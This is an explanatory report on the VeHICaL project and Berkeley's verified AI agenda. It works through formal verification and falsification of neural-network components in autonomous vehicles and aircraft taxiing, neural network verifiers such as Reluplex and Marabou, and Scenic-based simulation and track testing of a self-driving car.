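# VeHICaL's place in verified AI research and its relation to AI safety

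## The VeHICaL project and the goal of verified AI

VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) was a research project on machines that people and software control jointly, such as a car that has a driver but can brake by itself. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding it in September 2016, and Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led it. The researchers wanted to design such machines so that one could prove mathematically that they behave safely.

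A few months earlier, Seshia and two Berkeley colleagues, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, had published a research agenda for what they call verified AI, meaning AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematically stated requirements. The agenda is broader than VeHICaL because it covers any system that contains machine learning, with or without a human operator. The three also explain why the proofs that VeHICaL promised are so hard to get when the system contains a neural network.

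### The award, the team and the aim

The NSF award was $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Berkeley received $3.59 million of it, according to Grantome, a site that republishes grant data. The award record, Seshia's *CPS* (2018), gives the period as 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2021. The end date later moved to at least August 2022, the date on the project slides by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, *VeHICaL*.

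Seshia's co-investigators at Berkeley were Ruzena Bajcsy, Tom Griffiths, Shankar Sastry and Claire Tomlin. Richard Murray ran the work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Cynthia Sturton ran it at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. By the first annual meeting, in September 2017, *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017) also listed Björn Hartmann of Berkeley. The group covered control theory, formal methods, robotics, cognitive science, interface design and security.

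Their subject was the "human cyber-physical system". A cyber-physical system is physical machinery under software control, and the human version adds an operator. The award abstract divides the work into four thrusts:

- mathematical languages for modelling these systems
- computational techniques for learning, verification and control
- design and validation of sensors and human-machine interfaces
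- empirical evaluation on semi-autonomous vehicles, meaning cars with drivers and drones with operators

The plan was distinctive because it called for designing the controller and the interface together, whereas engineers often build the controller first and the interface separately. A proof of the controller's safety might assume that the driver takes over within four seconds of a warning. Whether drivers manage that depends on the warning, what else the dashboard shows and how drowsy they are, so the proof depends on the interface too. VeHICaL's researchers therefore wanted one set of models and requirements for the whole system, with requirements covering the controller, the rules for passing control between driver and software, the user interface, and privacy. The abstract raises the prospect of "provable guarantees on system behavior with humans in the loop", which is a very ambitious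 goal for a system that includes a person.

### What formal verification does

Formal verification starts with a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a requirement Φ. A program called a verifier then checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does, some verifiers also produce a proof that other software can check. If it doesn't, the verifier normally returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the requirement.

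Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use a car with automatic emergency braking as their example. A camera films the road, a neural network checks the images for obstacles, and a controller brakes when the network detects one. These parts make up S. The road, the weather, other road users and the driver belong to E. Φ is the requirement that the moving car always keeps some minimum distance from everything else on the road.

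In an invented example, the minimum distance is 2 metres, the car's top speed is 15 metres per second (54 km/h), braking starts half a second after detection, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second on a dry road. At speed v, the car travels 0.5v metres before braking starts and v²/12 metres while braking. At top speed the total is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres, and at any lower speed it is less. So if the network reports every stationary obstacle while the car is still at least 28.25 metres away, the car never comes within 2 metres of one. This small proof covers every speed up to 15 metres per second at once, which no amount of test driving could do.

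If E also includes wet roads, where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the stopping distance at top speed rises to 45 metres. A verifier would then return a counterexample in which the car is travelling at top speed on a wet road, an obstacle is first reported at 30 metres, and the car hits it. The earlier proof is still valid, but it assumes an environment without rain, so it does not apply to a real car on a wet road.

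### Proof and falsification

This arithmetic works because the example leaves out how the network finds obstacles. When S includes the real network, a proof is usually infeasible, so engineers turn to falsification, a guided search for runs that break the requirement. The search uses a score for each simulated run, called a robustness value, which here could be the smallest gap during the run minus the required 2 metres. A run with a smallest gap of 3.1 metres scores +1.1, and one with a smallest gap of 0.5 metres scores −1.5.

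A search program picks a scene (the distance to the car ahead, its colour, the time of day), and a simulator renders the camera image. The network classifies the image, the simulated brakes respond or fail to, and the search program uses the resulting safety score to look for a scene where the car does worse. A negative score means the car has violated its safety requirement. This counterexample is as conclusive about the simulated car as one from a verifier, but even ten thousand positive scores do not prove that the car is safe in untested scenes.

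Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry define formal methods broadly, as any technique that makes some use of formal specification, verification or synthesis. This includes simulation and testing when a formal requirement guides them. Chip designers use the term in the same way, but a reader who takes "verified" to mean "proved" could be misled. One of the first-year results that Seshia and colleagues presented in 2017 is called "Verification of Learning-based CPS". The matching publication is probably that year's *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, which, judging by its title, searches for failures but does not prove that there are none.

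One reason to settle for less than proof is theoretical. A car is a hybrid system, meaning its motion is continuous while its software switches between discrete modes such as cruising and braking. Even for linear hybrid systems, a mathematically simple class, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a given state, though verifiers can still succeed on particular systems.

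### Writing a requirement when nobody can define a pedestrian

UC Berkeley's page on verified AI traces the agenda to the paper *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2016. The agenda now has five challenges. The first three concern the verifier's inputs (requirement, environment and system), the fourth concerns the computation, and the fifth concerns the design process.

The first difficulty with the requirement concerns the camera images. Verifying the neural network by itself would require a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one. Replacing the network with hand-written code would not solve the problem, because the task would still lack a formal definition.

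Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose starting with a specification for the whole system. A requirement such as "keep 2 metres from everything" is easy to state precisely, and engineers can work backwards from it to what the network must do. In the example, the network must report a stationary obstacle before the car is within 28.25 metres of it. Missing a parked van at 80 metres is harmless if the network finds it at 60, but if the car is at top speed and the network doesn't find the van until 25 metres, the car breaks the 2-metre requirement. Engineers can use the derived constraint to tell which mistakes matter, and so which images to focus on in testing.

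Stating the requirement at the system level is a good choice, but it shifts much of the difficulty from the specification Φ to the environment model E. The constraint still contains the word "obstacle", so someone has to know where the obstacles are to check it. That is easy in a simulator, where the program placed them, but on a real road it means trusting another sensor or a human label. The analysis must also cover the whole path from the scene to the brakes, including how light on a wet street becomes pixels.

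For requirements, the agenda also calls for combining yes-or-no rules with numerical scores, for instance by ranking collision avoidance above staying in lane. It also calls for specification mining, in which algorithms infer a formal requirement from data or demonstrations. Machine learning engineers often have only labelled examples to define correct behaviour, and those cover a finite set of inputs, whereas a formal requirement covers every possible input.

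### Assumptions that the car can check

Modelling the environment is at least as hard. The traditional cautious method is to let the environment do anything within broad limits. This is useless for a car, because if other drivers may swerve at any moment, a crash is always possible and the verifier returns endless uninformative counterexamples. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend using probabilities where someone can estimate them reliably and worst-case assumptions elsewhere. Scenic, a Berkeley programming language for describing distributions over traffic scenes, follows this principle. For human behaviour, the three researchers suggest that experts outline a model, that its details be learned from data, and that the system keep updating it while driving.

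A device driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface, whereas a car relies on noisy sensors that capture only part of its surroundings. The car's designers also cannot anticipate every variable that might matter.

The proposed remedy is introspective environment modelling. An algorithm examines S and looks for assumptions, A, under which S is guaranteed to satisfy Φ, whereas the usual approach is to fix E and ask whether S is safe. The car then checks A while it drives. In the example, A includes the assumption that the road is dry enough for the car to slow by 6 metres per second every second. If the wheels start to slip, that assumption has failed, and the car can slow to 11 metres per second, at which even the wet-road stopping distance fits within the 28.25 metres.

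A should be as weak an assumption as possible, because a car that is safe only on empty roads would raise the alarm whenever there was traffic. The algorithm must be able to find A in reasonable time, and the sensors must be able to monitor it. Where there is a driver, A should also translate into an explanation of why the car cannot guarantee safety, which connects it to VeHICaL's interest in interfaces.

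The demand about sensors looks like the hardest to meet. A car can measure road grip, but it can't check the assumption that "the network will report every obstacle in time", at least not with the same camera, because a network that misses a pedestrian doesn't report the miss. UC Berkeley therefore asks for assumptions that *reliable* sensors can monitor, which for perception means a second source of information that engineers trust more than the network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry reported in 2022 that extracting such assumptions had worked in simple cases but was not yet practical.

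### The network, the computation and the design

The third challenge is the learned system. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values, and networks in the group's braking experiments had up to 60 million parameters. The principles for this challenge are to replace the network with a simpler abstraction, to have learning systems supply explanations that a verifier can use, and to search over meaningful features of the scene instead of raw pixels. An engineer learns more from a failure that appears when the car ahead changes colour than from one that appears only when a few hand-picked pixels change.

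The agenda calls for computational tools that return quantities as well as yes-or-no answers, and for ways to generate training and test data under formal constraints. One such method, control improvisation, produces random examples that must be valid and sufficiently varied, and should resemble real ones. The agenda also calls for modular reasoning. Engineers normally verify a large system part by part and combine the results, but this requires a specification for each part, and perception has none. The agenda therefore proposes inferring the missing specifications from the system-level requirement.

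The last challenge is to build systems that are correct from the start. A training procedure can feed counterexamples back to the network, or a designer can compute a safe envelope in advance and let the learned controller adjust itself only within it. Runtime assurance covers whatever these methods leave unverified. A monitor checks the unverified component and switches to a simpler, verified backup when necessary. Seshia and his co-authors regard this as essential because they expect there will always be environments for which nobody has a proof.

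### How the agenda changed, and what belongs to VeHICaL

The agenda's first version dates from mid-2016, before the VeHICaL award began, and acknowledges other funding, including two earlier NSF grants. Later versions acknowledge the VeHICaL award. The revised statement published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022 acknowledges the NSF in general terms, along with the defence research agency DARPA and others.

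The content also changed. In 2016 the five challenges were environment modelling, specification, system modelling, the generation of training and test data, and scalability, with one principle for each. By 2022 data generation and scalability had been merged into a single challenge about computation, correct-by-construction design had been added as the fifth, and each challenge had three principles. By then there were also working tools to cite.

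The VeHICaL website lists Scenic as project software, along with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulations for failures. It also lists the 2017 falsification paper and a 2019 framework for runtime assurance. Caltech's *VeHICaL* page credits the award for Murray's work on safety guarantees for cars that follow shared rules of the road.

Other work is harder to attribute to VeHICaL. The website's publication list leaves out Seshia's 2019 paper on introspective environment modelling and the two industrial case studies of 2020, one on an aircraft taxiing system and one on a self-driving car. But the list's editors call it partial, it stops in early 2020, and the case studies use the project's tools. The 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI is more weakly connected to VeHICaL, mainly through Seshia, who is one of its many authors.

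## Two ways to verify an aircraft taxiing network

DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy research program in August of that year, to find ways of showing that vehicles which rely on machine learning are safe. Showing through physical trials alone that a driverless vehicle is as safe as a human-operated one could take millions of trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces that number, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare, serious accidents. The program therefore aimed at "continual assurance", in which monitors keep updating the safety evidence from the design stage while the system operates. Teams tested their tools on aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle. Berkeley worked on aircraft taxiing with Boeing and others. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports a live exercise in which the tools routed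 a small aircraft around an obstacle, and stopped it when something obscured the camera.

TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental taxiing system. A neural network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the plane's distance to the left or right of the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. This is a system-level specification, so the network may sometimes misjudge the position as long as the plane stays within that limit.

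### Searching for failures with VerifAI

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced. Both papers list the VeHICaL award and Assured Autonomy among their funders. VerifAI automates falsification. For TaxiNet, a sampler picks the time of day, cloud type, amount of rain, and the plane's starting position and heading. The flight simulator X-Plane then renders the camera images and moves the plane for 30 seconds while TaxiNet steers. The sampler can use the run's robustness value to choose the next conditions.

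The team described the range of conditions in Scenic. Uniform random sampling and Halton sampling, which spreads the runs evenly over the range, both ignore the scores. A cross-entropy sampler uses the scores to shift gradually towards conditions that produced low ones. In an earlier test on a simulated car, Dreossi and colleagues used score-guided search to find that a network missed traffic cones when the car behind them was orange.

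For Boeing's requirement, the robustness value is 1.5 metres minus the plane's largest distance from the centreline. But many of the tests started the plane up to 8 metres off the centreline, which breaks the requirement immediately. In those tests, the team gave the plane 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the run, so the robustness value effectively depends only on the plane's position after the tenth second.

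TaxiNet did badly even so. In over 4,000 runs with randomly sampled conditions, it met the weakened requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway altogether 9.1% of the time. Boeing had not told the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim at known gaps. (The published figures come from a copy that Berkeley later trained itself, which behaved much like Boeing's.)

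To find out why the plane strayed, Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each condition. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the usual markings disappear. On clear days it did very well at noon but poorly at two or three in the afternoon, even though the runway was still bright. The team noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, so they reran the tests with shadows turned off, which is possible in a simulator but not at an airport. The afternoon problem disappeared.

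The team also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. Every one now met the requirement, so the network was at fault and not the controller. They then retrained the network in several ways, keeping the number of training images the same:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the weakened requirement | Left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
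| Retrained on randomly sampled conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread (Halton) conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version has the best overall results, but it still typically drifts by several metres at the intersection, and it does worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Retraining on failures can also make the network worse. When the team trained the 82% version further with extra pictures of the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%. They say a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant this prototype for deployment.

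VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it can't rule out a failure in runs it hasn't tried. DARPA's 2020 article describes the Boeing group's technologies as "capable of provably enhancing system safety", but "provably" is too strong for VerifAI. If a future version of the network passed 4,000 random runs without a failure, one could say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,300 runs, provided the conditions follow the same distribution and the simulator is accurate. A fleet that taxied 1,300 times a day could still have about one failure a day. The result also wouldn't apply to night or snow, which the tests left out.

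### How a verifier handles a ReLU

A neural network verifier works on the network's equations, so it can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The network's nonlinear units make this difficult. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The rest of a simple network is linear, and computers solve linear problems quickly.

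An invented network with a single ReLU shows the method. The input x lies between −1 and 2, the unit computes h = max(0, x), and the output is y = h − 0.5x. The claim is that y never exceeds 1. A verifier looks for a counterexample in each of the unit's two cases:

- If x is at least 0, then h = x and y = 0.5x. For y to exceed 1, x would have to exceed 2, which is out of range.
- If x is below 0, then h = 0 and y = −0.5x. For y to exceed 1, x would have to be below −2, which is also out of range.

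Neither case contains a counterexample, so the claim is true for every x in the range.

If x were always between 0.5 and 2, the unit would always be active and one case would be enough. Each unit whose input could have either sign doubles the number of combinations, so n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ linear problems. Ten such units can produce 1,024, and 300 can produce about 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this splitting in practice. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily not match and correcting mismatches as it goes. One of the paper's examples asks whether a network that adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) can produce an output between 0.5 and 1 from an input between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5. It then sets the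 output of max(0, x) to 0.5, followed by that unit's input and x. After one more adjustment to the other unit, all the constraints hold, so the algorithm has shown without splitting that the answer is yes.

Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and the team found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The running time is still exponential in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect an algorithm that is fast on every network.

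The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers were considering replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs such as the distance to the other aircraft. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. In about 11 hours of computing, Reluplex proved for all 42 networks tested that they never report "clear of conflict" in two situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. On another property it found a genuine counterexample. One weakness is that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated error but could not guarantee that rounding never invalidated a proof.

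Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a rewrite of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program still postpones splitting, but by default it now adds up the disagreements between ReLU inputs and outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero. When it has to split, it picks the unit with the largest effect on that total. For some of its proofs, it can also produce a certificate that a separate checker can verify.

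### What verifiers can handle now

Marabou came second in the field's annual competition in 2023 but did not take part in 2026. The leading tools now run on graphics processors and start by computing bounds. In the invented network, h lies between 0 and 2 and −0.5x lies between −1 and 0.5, so y can be at most 2.5. That bound is true but too loose to prove that y stays below 1, so a verifier tightens it or splits the problem and tries again.

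*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

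The size of a network is only part of the difficulty. The problems on that classifier concern whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph can change the label, a far narrower question than whether the network recognises every obstacle. The winner solved 38 of 60 deliberately hard problems about smaller image classifiers. The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that others can check.

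### Applying proof to the taxiing task

A verifier needs a precisely defined set of inputs. For ACAS Xu the set is easy to define, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a taxiing network the set would be every runway image the camera might take, which is as hard to define as the set of images that contain a pedestrian.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around this by replacing the camera with a generative network. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different person, but Mykel Kochenderfer is an author of both papers.) The network they verified, TinyTaxiNet, is different from the one Berkeley tested and takes a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels as input. They trained the generative network to produce similar images, using 10,000 from one 200-metre stretch of runway in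 X-Plane.

The generator takes four numbers. Two are the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading, and the other two stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Because most verifiers need networks with a simple structure, the researchers trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator and connected its output to TinyTaxiNet's input. The combined network takes the four numbers and estimates the plane's position and heading, and a simple formula turns those estimates into a steering angle.

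For the proof, the researchers divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They used a modified version of DeepZ, not Reluplex or Marabou. It pushes bounds through the network and splits the inputs where the bounds are too loose. From the steering angles and the equations of motion, the researchers work out every cell the plane could reach next, including any cell they can't rule out. Repeating this gives a set of cells that contains every possible path.

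They proved that a plane starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline. They also proved that a plane starting up to 10 metres off the centreline and up to 10 degrees off course reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They did not prove that the plane meets Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

All of this holds for images the generator can produce. The generator produced strange images at the extremes of its two extra inputs, so the researchers narrowed their range from ±1 to ±0.8. That is reasonable, but it shows how much the meaning of the proof depends on choices about the generator. They checked the generator by measuring how closely it could match each training image. This is useful evidence, but it is empirical and can't reveal kinds of image that the training set lacks.

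### Tighter proofs and a better stand-in for the camera

Rounding outwards makes the proof safe but pessimistic. The original method pairs the most extreme heading in a cell with the most extreme steering angle, even if no single position in the cell produces both, and then rounds up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both errors by analysing the network and the equations of motion together, and by treating two steps as one. This shrank the estimated region where the plane finally settles from 661 cells to 240. On a harder task, in which a car must brake for a stopped vehicle, their method left 38.7% of the starting cells undecided.

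In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett improved the image generator that stands in for the camera. Its extra inputs, unlike the old generator's, are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof over a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions. The smallest version has about a fifth as many parameters as the old generator and was more accurate on taxiing images that neither was trained on. The researchers did not produce a new taxiing proof, but they advanced verification on the braking task by settling all 10,000 cells of Cai and colleagues' version. Of these, 6,536 are safe, and each of the other 3,464 contains at least one failure. The computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

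### What each approach establishes

| | VerifAI's tests | Proof by Katz, Corso and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The best version fails in 14% of sampled runs | No path from the certified starting cells leaves the runway |
| Network | TaxiNet, as trained at Berkeley | TinyTaxiNet, with 8 by 16 grey pixels |
| Requirement | Within 1.5 m of the centreline after 10 seconds | Within 10 m, and eventually near the centre |
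| Conditions | Daylight hours, varied cloud and rain, starts along 2,000 m of runway | Any image the generator can draw, after training on 200 m of runway |
| Depends on | X-Plane's images and physics, and the choice of distribution | The generator, the equations of motion and the verifier's code |

The 14% failure rate and the proof don't contradict each other, because they concern different networks, requirements and conditions. The proof leaves out much of what made TaxiNet fail. Katz, Corso and colleagues list other weather and times of day as future work, and their stretch of runway starts about 300 metres along, whereas TaxiNet's worst trouble was at an intersection more than a kilometre further on. A new generator that covered dawn, moving shadows and intersections would make verification harder, and if TinyTaxiNet shares TaxiNet's weaknesses, no proof would exist.

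VerifAI's tests are probably more useful to an engineer trying to improve TaxiNet, because they covered realistic conditions and helped trace failures to specific causes. Only the proof rules out every failure within its assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that the artificial camera can stand in for the real one. Even for the more accurate 2026 model, Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

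## Testing a self-driving car, and standards for describing scenarios

Berkeley's tests of TaxiNet all took place in a flight simulator, so they could not show whether a real aircraft would fail in the same conditions. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) were able to make that comparison for a self-driving car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, they looked for failures in simulation and then repeated some of the tests on a closed track. Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia, who had also worked on the TaxiNet study, collaborated with engineers from the electronics company LG and the motoring association AAA. The paper acknowledges funding from both VeHICaL and Assured Autonomy, and a later summary slide by Seshia and colleagues presents the study as one of VeHICaL's results.

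### A scenario written as a program

In the test scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on. The team described this in Scenic, which began in Seshia's research group and which Fremont now maintains, according to Scenic's *Credits*. Without the line that sets the direction the pedestrian faces, the pedestrian's part of the program is:

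```
ped = Pedestrian at 19.782 @ 225.680,
    with behavior Hesitate,
    with startDelay (7, 15),
    with walkDistance (4, 7),
    with hesitateTime (1, 3)
```

The first line puts the pedestrian at a fixed point on the map. The pedestrian sets off between 7 and 15 seconds after the car does, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, pauses for 1 to 3 seconds and carries on. Every value within each range is equally likely.

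Each run of the program gives a different test, such as one with a delay of 10.54 seconds, a walk of 4.50 metres and a pause of 2.67 seconds. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over tests. A quarter of the tests have a delay between 10 and 12 seconds and a third have a walk of less than 5 metres, so one in twelve has both.

The pedestrian program covers one junction and varies three numbers, mainly because those were what the team could control on the track. Scenic can describe far more varied scenarios. For example, a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic might pick any three-lane road in a city and vary the gaps between the cars.

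The main requirement was that the car's centre stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, and its side is 0.95 metres away. The requirement therefore leaves only 40 centimetres in front of the bumper but more than 1.5 metres at the side, so a car passing beside a pedestrian can violate it without a near miss.

### From simulation to the track

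The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California. The team recorded its streets with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and used the recordings to build a detailed virtual copy for LG's driving simulator. Apollo 3.5, open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ. VerifAI sampled 1,294 tests from the Scenic program and ran them in the simulator, where about 2% violated the requirement.

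Track tests take much more time and labour than simulations. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs, so the team chose only seven tests. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three were safe in simulation but close to unsafe cases, so a small change in the pedestrian's timing could make them fail. The other two were safe in simulation, and so were similar cases.

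On the track, a motorised platform pulled a jointed dummy across the road. The platform could not start itself after a set delay, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. The team did 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, with unsafe neighbours | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe neighbours | 2 | 5 | 0 |

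In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. It braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused. Of the 15 runs that should have been safe according to the simulation, 14 were.

If simulation results were unrelated to track results, a split this uneven would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the 23 runs as independent when they repeat only seven tests. Simulation also saved a lot of searching. Seven tests picked at random from the Scenic program would have had only about a 13% chance of including one that was unsafe in simulation. The study can't show that simulation picks tests better than an experienced test engineer, because the team ran no hand-picked tests for comparison.

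The team replayed the recordings to find out why the car had failed. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. These results are good evidence for the verified AI agenda's preference for system-level specifications because, if the diagnoses are right, testing the pedestrian detector alone would have missed five of the six failures.

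### The gap between simulation and reality

Individual runs often differed a lot from their simulations. In one test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres on its first run. In another test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs.

Some of this variation came from imprecise triggering of the dummy. To see how much would remain without that imprecision, the team took four track runs with accurate GPS records, extracted the actual timings, and simulated each run five more times with those timings. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. Two runs are 1 apart if they differ only by one metre at a single point, or only in that one is a second late throughout.

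The simulated runs were on average 5 to 11 away from the real ones, and 1 to 4 away from each other. LG's simulator is deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations must come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The researchers could only partly explain the larger gap between the simulated and real runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. Sparser simulated lidar data and different computer hardware may also have contributed.

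A bound on the Skorokhod metric would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality. Suppose the real car is never more than 5 metres from where the simulation puts it. Then, ignoring errors in timing, the simulated car has to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee that the real car stays at least 2.5 metres away. The simulated car came within 6 metres of the pedestrian in all seven tests. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough, because they measured the error on four runs, and a guarantee needs a bound that covers every run.

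### Did Scenic influence the industry standard?

In slides from November 2019, Seshia and other VeHICaL researchers list "Advice to NHTSA project on AV Test Cases" under industrial impact. NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. Scenic resembles a later industry standard, ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL, which raises the question of whether Berkeley's work shaped it.

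ASAM is an association of about 300 carmakers, suppliers, software companies and research institutes. With its OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), an engineer can specify that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. Software then has to find speeds and paths that fit. In ASAM's 2020 concept paper, as in Scenic, every value in a range is equally likely unless the engineer chooses another distribution.

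That concept paper summarises the work of about 90 contributors and takes its examples from M-SDL, a language made by Foretellix, which develops testing software for automated vehicles. Foretellix announced that it had contributed M-SDL's concepts to ASAM's working group. ASAM (2022) released the new language as OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0 that July and planned to merge it with an older XML format by the end of 2024, but the two are still separate. According to ASAM (2026), the current version of the language is 2.2.0, released on 19 March 2026.

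The route from M-SDL to the standard is therefore well documented, but there is no comparable evidence for Scenic. ASAM credits 26 organisations with writing the standard, including Foretellix, BMW, Bosch and Siemens. The list does not include Berkeley or its track partners, AAA and LG. None of the nine entries in the concept paper's bibliography is about Scenic or from Berkeley. ASAM's *Normative references* for the 2022 version also omit Scenic, but this is weak evidence because such lists mostly name other standards.

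Fremont and colleagues point out that M-SDL is similar to Scenic and that Scenic came first. They don't claim that anyone at Foretellix or ASAM borrowed from Scenic, and the order of release doesn't show that anyone did. The languages also differ in approach. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) classifies Scenic as operational, meaning that the engineer spells out how each road user behaves. OpenSCENARIO DSL is declarative, meaning that the engineer states what should happen and leaves the rest to software. The contrast isn't absolute, since Scenic programs can include constraints too, but parallel development seems the most likely explanation for the similarity.

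Scenic did have a practical advantage in its free tools. VerifAI has been open source since 2019. Bartocci and colleagues believe their program, RoadLogic, is the first open-source tool to turn OpenSCENARIO DSL descriptions into simulations automatically. It appeared more than three years after the standard's release.

The advice to NHTSA is harder to assess because the slides give no details, and there seems to be no published account of what the advice was or whether the agency used it. A month after the slides, NHTSA published *Review of Simulation Frameworks and Standards Related to Driving Scenarios* (Schnelle, Salaani and colleagues, 2019), which found no widely adopted scenario format. Simulators most often supported RoadXML and the OpenX family, which includes the older OpenSCENARIO format. The review has sections on eight ways to specify scenarios, but none on Scenic. The advice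 may have gone to a different NHTSA project.

VeHICaL's summary slide also mentions the Safe Drive Initiative, again without explaining the project's part in it. The World Economic Forum's *Roadmap to ‘Virtual Driver’s licence’ for Autonomous Vehicles Can Accelerate Development* (2020) announced the initiative's scenario-based framework, which regulators could use to certify a basic level of safety before a vehicle reaches public roads. The project's best-documented industrial connection is still with AAA and LG, which took part in the joint track study. An LG engineer also contributed code to Scenic.

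### What regulators require

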